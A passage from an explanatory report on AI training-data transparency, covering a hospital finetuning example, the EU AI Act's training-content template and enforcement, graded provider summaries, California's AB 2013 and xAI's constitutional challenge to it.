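| Test for bias | In 200 cases, the advice changed 7 times when only the patient's ethnicity changed, and 3 times when staff repeated the question unchanged |
| Training log | Hashes of the data, code and finished model; name of the person who approved its release |
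| Corrections | List of errors found since release, with dates and a contact address |

The accuracy check is useful because it gives the sample size. Six errors in 300 answers is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. The 5,700 unread answers may therefore contain about 114 more errors, or anywhere from 40 to 250. An entry that read "checked by pharmacists" would have sounded more reassuring, but the hospital could not have estimated the remaining errors from it.

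In the bias test, three answers in 200 changed when the questions were repeated because of the model's ordinary inconsistency, so the seven changes after altering ethnicity are weak evidence of discrimination. The filtering entry is more concerning because the developer lost a larger share of the queries from patients who needed an interpreter. A hospital with many such patients should test the model on their questions before using it.

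Outsiders could check the hashes, and a cryptographic proof could confirm which examples the finetuning run used. Another pharmacist would have to read a sample of the answers to check the error rate, so the developer would need to give at least one independent reviewer access to the data.

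## Laws that require public disclosure of training data

An outside expert, such as a pharmacist, can read a sample of a developer's training data only with the developer's permission. Two laws now require developers to publish at least an outline of their data. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI that the public can use. EU legislators had mainly copyright holders in mind, so the EU outline gives more information about the text's sources than about its accuracy.

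### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers, including those of free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to finetuning. The summary need not include text that a system only looks up while answering, such as the current guidelines that a hospital puts in its prompts.

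The form begins with the model's name, the languages in the data, the latest date of collection and the amount of text. For the amount, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. HC4, the healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens, would fall in the same band as a corpus a hundred times its size. Providers do not have to reveal how much each source contributed.

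The required detail then depends on the type of source:

| Source | What the provider must name | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each "large" one, with a link | The content of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Nothing | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The main ones that are publicly known | The type, nature and language of the rest |
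| Pages the provider scraped | Its crawlers, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The types of site and content, and the period of collection |
| Data from users | Nothing | Whether it used any, and which of its services collected it |
| Text that AI models wrote | The general-purpose models, if they are on the market | Any other models |
| Anything else, such as answers that experts wrote | Nothing | The sources and the data |

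A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. This threshold can let a provider leave a specialist corpus unnamed. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only those above 300 billion. It could include the whole of HC4 and describe it as scientific text, without naming it. It would have to name HC4 only if its public text datasets totalled less than about 3 trillion tokens.

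The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the copyright holders signed the agreements and already know about them. This makes sense for copyright but not for medicine, because doctors did not sign the agreements. If a provider licensed a medical publisher's archive, a doctor would learn only that the provider had licensed some text.

The list of domain names is more informative. A large company that scraped a million sites would have to list 100,000 of them. A small company may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. But a name such as "example.com" covers everything on the site, so for a blog post about an invented disease, the list would show only the platform that hosts it. Sites are also ranked by quantity of text, so one that publishes a few short, authoritative guidelines could easily be left off the list.

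One of the Commission's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, so that they can prevent discrimination. The form does little to serve this aim. Providers must describe the geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics of the content they scraped, but for the training data as a whole they need to give regional or demographic details only where these are "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. A provider that has never counted how often its corpus mentions Black or elderly patients can therefore leave this information out.

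Providers have to disclose even less about their filters. They must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child abuse material, but the Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices" from what they must disclose. This exclusion covers the quality filters that Deas and colleagues found more likely to remove African American Language, so a provider can use one without mentioning it. Reporting a check for retracted papers would also be optional.

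The section on AI-written text could help readers trace that text back from one model to the next, although each summary along the way has the same gaps. If GPT-4 wrote a medical model's finetuning examples, for instance, the medical model's provider must name GPT-4 and link to its summary where one exists.

### Companies that finetune someone else's model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model may count as the provider of the modified model. It then reports only the data it used for the modification, names the original model and links to that model's summary. A buyer would need to read both documents, but the original developer may not have published its summary.

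Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Most companies that specialise a model stay below this threshold. A hospital that finetunes on 6,000 answers uses a minute fraction of that computing power. Even one pass through all 89 billion tokens of HC4 would exceed the threshold only if the original model had been trained on fewer than about 267 billion tokens, and current models are trained on trillions.

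The original developer doesn't report the data either, because the form excludes data that customers supply to finetune a model for their own purposes. If a clinic finetunes a closed model through the developer's online service, nobody has to publish anything about the clinic's examples. The EU duty therefore covers the general text used to train the original model, but usually not the medical or legal text used to specialise it.

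### The summaries published so far

The EU duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. For newer models, the summary is due when the model enters the EU market. If the provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

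Few providers complied quickly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. Using the method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, they grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough) and usefulness (whether people can find the document and use it to exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data).

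The number of published summaries had risen to 80 by 2 December 2026, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's website for tracking them. The lab had graded 64 and was still assessing the other 16. Twelve of those 16 came from Microsoft, which has published summaries even for early models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, well before the 2027 deadline.

The lab also lists 46 models that need a summary, according to its preliminary analysis, but for which it could not find one. Fourteen are from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Some of these summaries may exist but be hard for the lab, or a hospital, to find, because a provider can cover several models with one document and there is no standard place to publish it.

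The grades for some of the models were as follows:

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
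| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Open projects scored much higher than large companies. No summary from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI scored above C+ on either measure. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries received the same pair of grades, and all eight of Anthropic's received D+ for usefulness.

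Whether the training data is open seems to affect the quality of a summary more than whether people can download the model or whether its developer is a commercial business. Anyone can download Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 4, but Phi-4 came last and Gemma 4 scored only C+ and C. Bria AI, a company that sells image models, received B+ and A+ for two of its summaries.

The template probably explains part of the gap. A project that trains mainly on large public datasets has to name them, while a company that relies on licensed text can comply by ticking a box, so the company's summary would be less useful even if it followed every instruction. But the lab also complains of vague and incomplete answers, and the template is no excuse for those.

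A summary can earn an A+ even if the training text it describes is inaccurate. For example, a summary that named a corpus full of retracted papers and gave a working link would deserve a high grade on both measures. None of the models on the lab's lists appears to be built for medicine or law, which is what one would expect from the rule on modified models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

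On 24 August the AI Office formally requested information from companies that provide general-purpose models for the first time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers whose models pose "systemic risk" received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Act uses this term for the dangers of the most advanced models.

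This first round of requests covered more than training summaries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked leading developers about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

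A missing summary could therefore prompt a request about copyright, but neither account mentions questions about bias or false claims. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not replying.

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not search the training data work by work for particular content. Anyone can file a complaint, as 高 notes, and companies that build on a model have a separate channel. A hospital with good reason to think a provider had left out a large dataset could use these routes. If the provider had named the dataset and the hospital complained that it contained outdated doses, there would be no breach of Article 53(1)(d) to report.

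### California's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers had to post their first disclosures by 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, whether people pay for them or not. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a newsletter's account of the law and the case against it, describes the topics that the "high-level summary" must cover:

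1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the data serves the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, for which a range is enough
4. The types of data
5. Whether the data includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or is all in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. Whether it includes personal information
8. Whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
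9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
10. When the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used it
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The ninth topic requires developers to disclose any cleaning and its purpose, whereas the EU form requires providers to describe only their measures against illegal content. A developer that had removed retracted papers could disclose that under this topic. But nothing in the list requires developers to report the share of each group that a filter removed, or to check whether statements are true.

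AB 2013 also applies more readily than the EU rule to companies that specialise models. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by finetuning that materially changes its performance. It sets no minimum size or threshold of computing power. A start-up that finetunes an open model into a health chatbot for Californians would have to describe its finetuning data.

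The statute's definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a company that builds a tool only for them need not publish a summary of the tool's training data. The law also exempts some security, aviation and national defence systems.

The disclosure law sets no specific penalty for violations. Sokhansanj expects California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. It is unclear how much detail the department could demand, because the disclosure law does not define "high-level".

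### xAI's challenge

xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. (The company has since been renamed SpaceXAI.) It makes three constitutional claims.

xAI's first claim against California's training data law rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Courts can treat a trade secret as property. xAI argues in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025), and that publishing a description of them would destroy that value.

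Sokhansanj explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information. This helps xAI's claim for its older models, because AB 2013 reaches back to systems released more than two years before California passed it. But xAI must also show that a high-level summary would reveal a secret, and California's lawyers reply that the company has not identified one.

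Second, xAI claims that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California asks for the more lenient test that courts apply to factual statements about products. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state regards transparency as "an important governmental interest".

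The lenient test covers only uncontroversial facts, and xAI suggests that concern about bias in AI, a politically disputed subject, helped motivate the law. Sokhansanj answers that the statute requires no reporting on bias. But California defends the summaries partly by arguing that they help people see where a system's biases might come from. A weaker link between the law and bias makes it easier to call the disclosures uncontroversial, but harder to argue that patients or buyers will learn about bias from them.

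xAI's third claim, under the Fourteenth Amendment, is that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. California points out that it asks only for a high-level description. This is reassuring about trade secrets but does not settle how general a description can be before it breaks the law.

On 4 March 2026 (some accounts say 5 March), Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is stricter than the test California wanted but easier to satisfy than the one xAI wanted. Bernal found that, on the evidence so far, xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

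xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not ruled. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, so the constitutional questions may stay open for much longer. Until then, developers must continue to publish.

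Several groups filed briefs in support of California. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers and two advocacy groups argue that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. This is one of the better arguments from a hospital's point of view, because a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence of ability if the model trained on the answers. But a developer would have to name its sources fairly precisely before anyone could find the exam among them.

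Other supporters emphasise the law's value to buyers of AI. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?*, written by participants in one of the briefs, argues that companies using AI to choose job applicants cannot judge their legal risk without some transparency. The Knight Institute adds that the law does not seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other AI transparency laws.

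### What readers learn from a published summary

OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013 shows how little a company can reveal while the law is in force. According to Popular AI, the document covers OpenAI's systems together and sorts their data into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018.

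A patient cannot tell from the description "public material" whether the chatbot might have learned from a hoax, because the term could include both a Cochrane review and the preprints about bixonimania. The patient does learn that the sources include information from users. This helps anyone deciding whether to type in a diagnosis, but it concerns privacy rather than accuracy.

A clinician may want to know whether the model learned the current guideline on a drug. A collection date of 2018 or later does not answer this, because a company may copy a page years after it was written. A dose recommended in 2011 and withdrawn in 2019 could enter a corpus in 2025. "Partnerships" might mean a medical publisher or a newspaper, and the clinician can't tell from "human trainers" whether the people who wrote the example answers about medicines had medical training.

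OpenAI's disclosure describes the company's systems together, so a hospital choosing between two of its models cannot use it to learn why one gives worse advice to elderly patients. Switching to a rival may not help, since xAI's disclosure, published while it fights the law, also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

This generality is not entirely OpenAI's doing. Even a developer that answered each question conscientiously could leave a buyer's main concerns untouched:

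| Buyer's question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on a particular medical corpus? | Yes or no only if the corpus is public and large enough, or otherwise well known | Sources or owners, in as much detail as "high-level" requires |
| How much of the text was medical? | Types of content, but not their shares | Number of data points, but not necessarily by subject |
| Which patients does the text describe? | Demographic details of scraped content; otherwise only if readily available | Not among the topics |
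| How old is the text? | Dates of collection | Dates of collection and first use |
| What did filters remove? | Measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| Did another model write some of it? | Yes, with the names of models on the market | Yes or no |
| Did anyone check the claims or remove retracted papers? | Only if the provider volunteers it | Only if the developer mentions it under cleaning |

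A summary is far more useful when it names a dataset that outsiders can download. Gracia could estimate the number of retracted papers in peS2o, and Hansen and colleagues could count racial terms near the names of diseases in RedPajama, only because both corpora were public. If a provider names peS2o, a buyer can look up Gracia's estimate without further help from the provider.

The buyer would still have to ask whether the provider removed those papers before training. The EU form calls for a general account of how a provider selected part of a large public dataset, which might not mention retractions. Even a confirmed error in the corpus is weak evidence about the model, as Gracia's test of a legal model showed. The buyer would learn what to ask the model, but would have to check its answers to see whether it repeats the claims.

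This favours models from projects such as Apertus, whose summaries the AI Accountability Lab rated highly. It offers little to a hospital that rents a closed model trained largely on licensed or private text, because the summary gives the hospital nothing to download and inspect.

### Rules on the content of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act directly regulates the quality of training data for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

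These requirements address false claims and representation bias far more directly than any public summary does. Providers must also consider the people they intend the system to be used on. But no company could show that billions of tokens are free of errors, and "to the best extent possible" does not specify how much effort is required. A company could clearly check a random sample from a finetuning set of 6,000 answers, but a court might accept much less for a pretraining corpus.

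Article 10 does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, which in the original Act include medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would act as their contact point.

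When the rules apply, providers will have to describe their data in technical documents written for regulators rather than patients. A company that builds a high-risk product on another developer's model can inspect its own finetuning data but will have trouble checking the pretraining text, which it has never seen. For that text, it depends on the developer's summary and any further documentation the developer supplies.

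China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding and require companies that offer such services to the public to take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a medical falsehood and a politically unwelcome fact could both count as defects in the data. A national standard on the security of pretraining and finetuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, so companies do not have to follow it unless another rule or a contract makes it compulsory.
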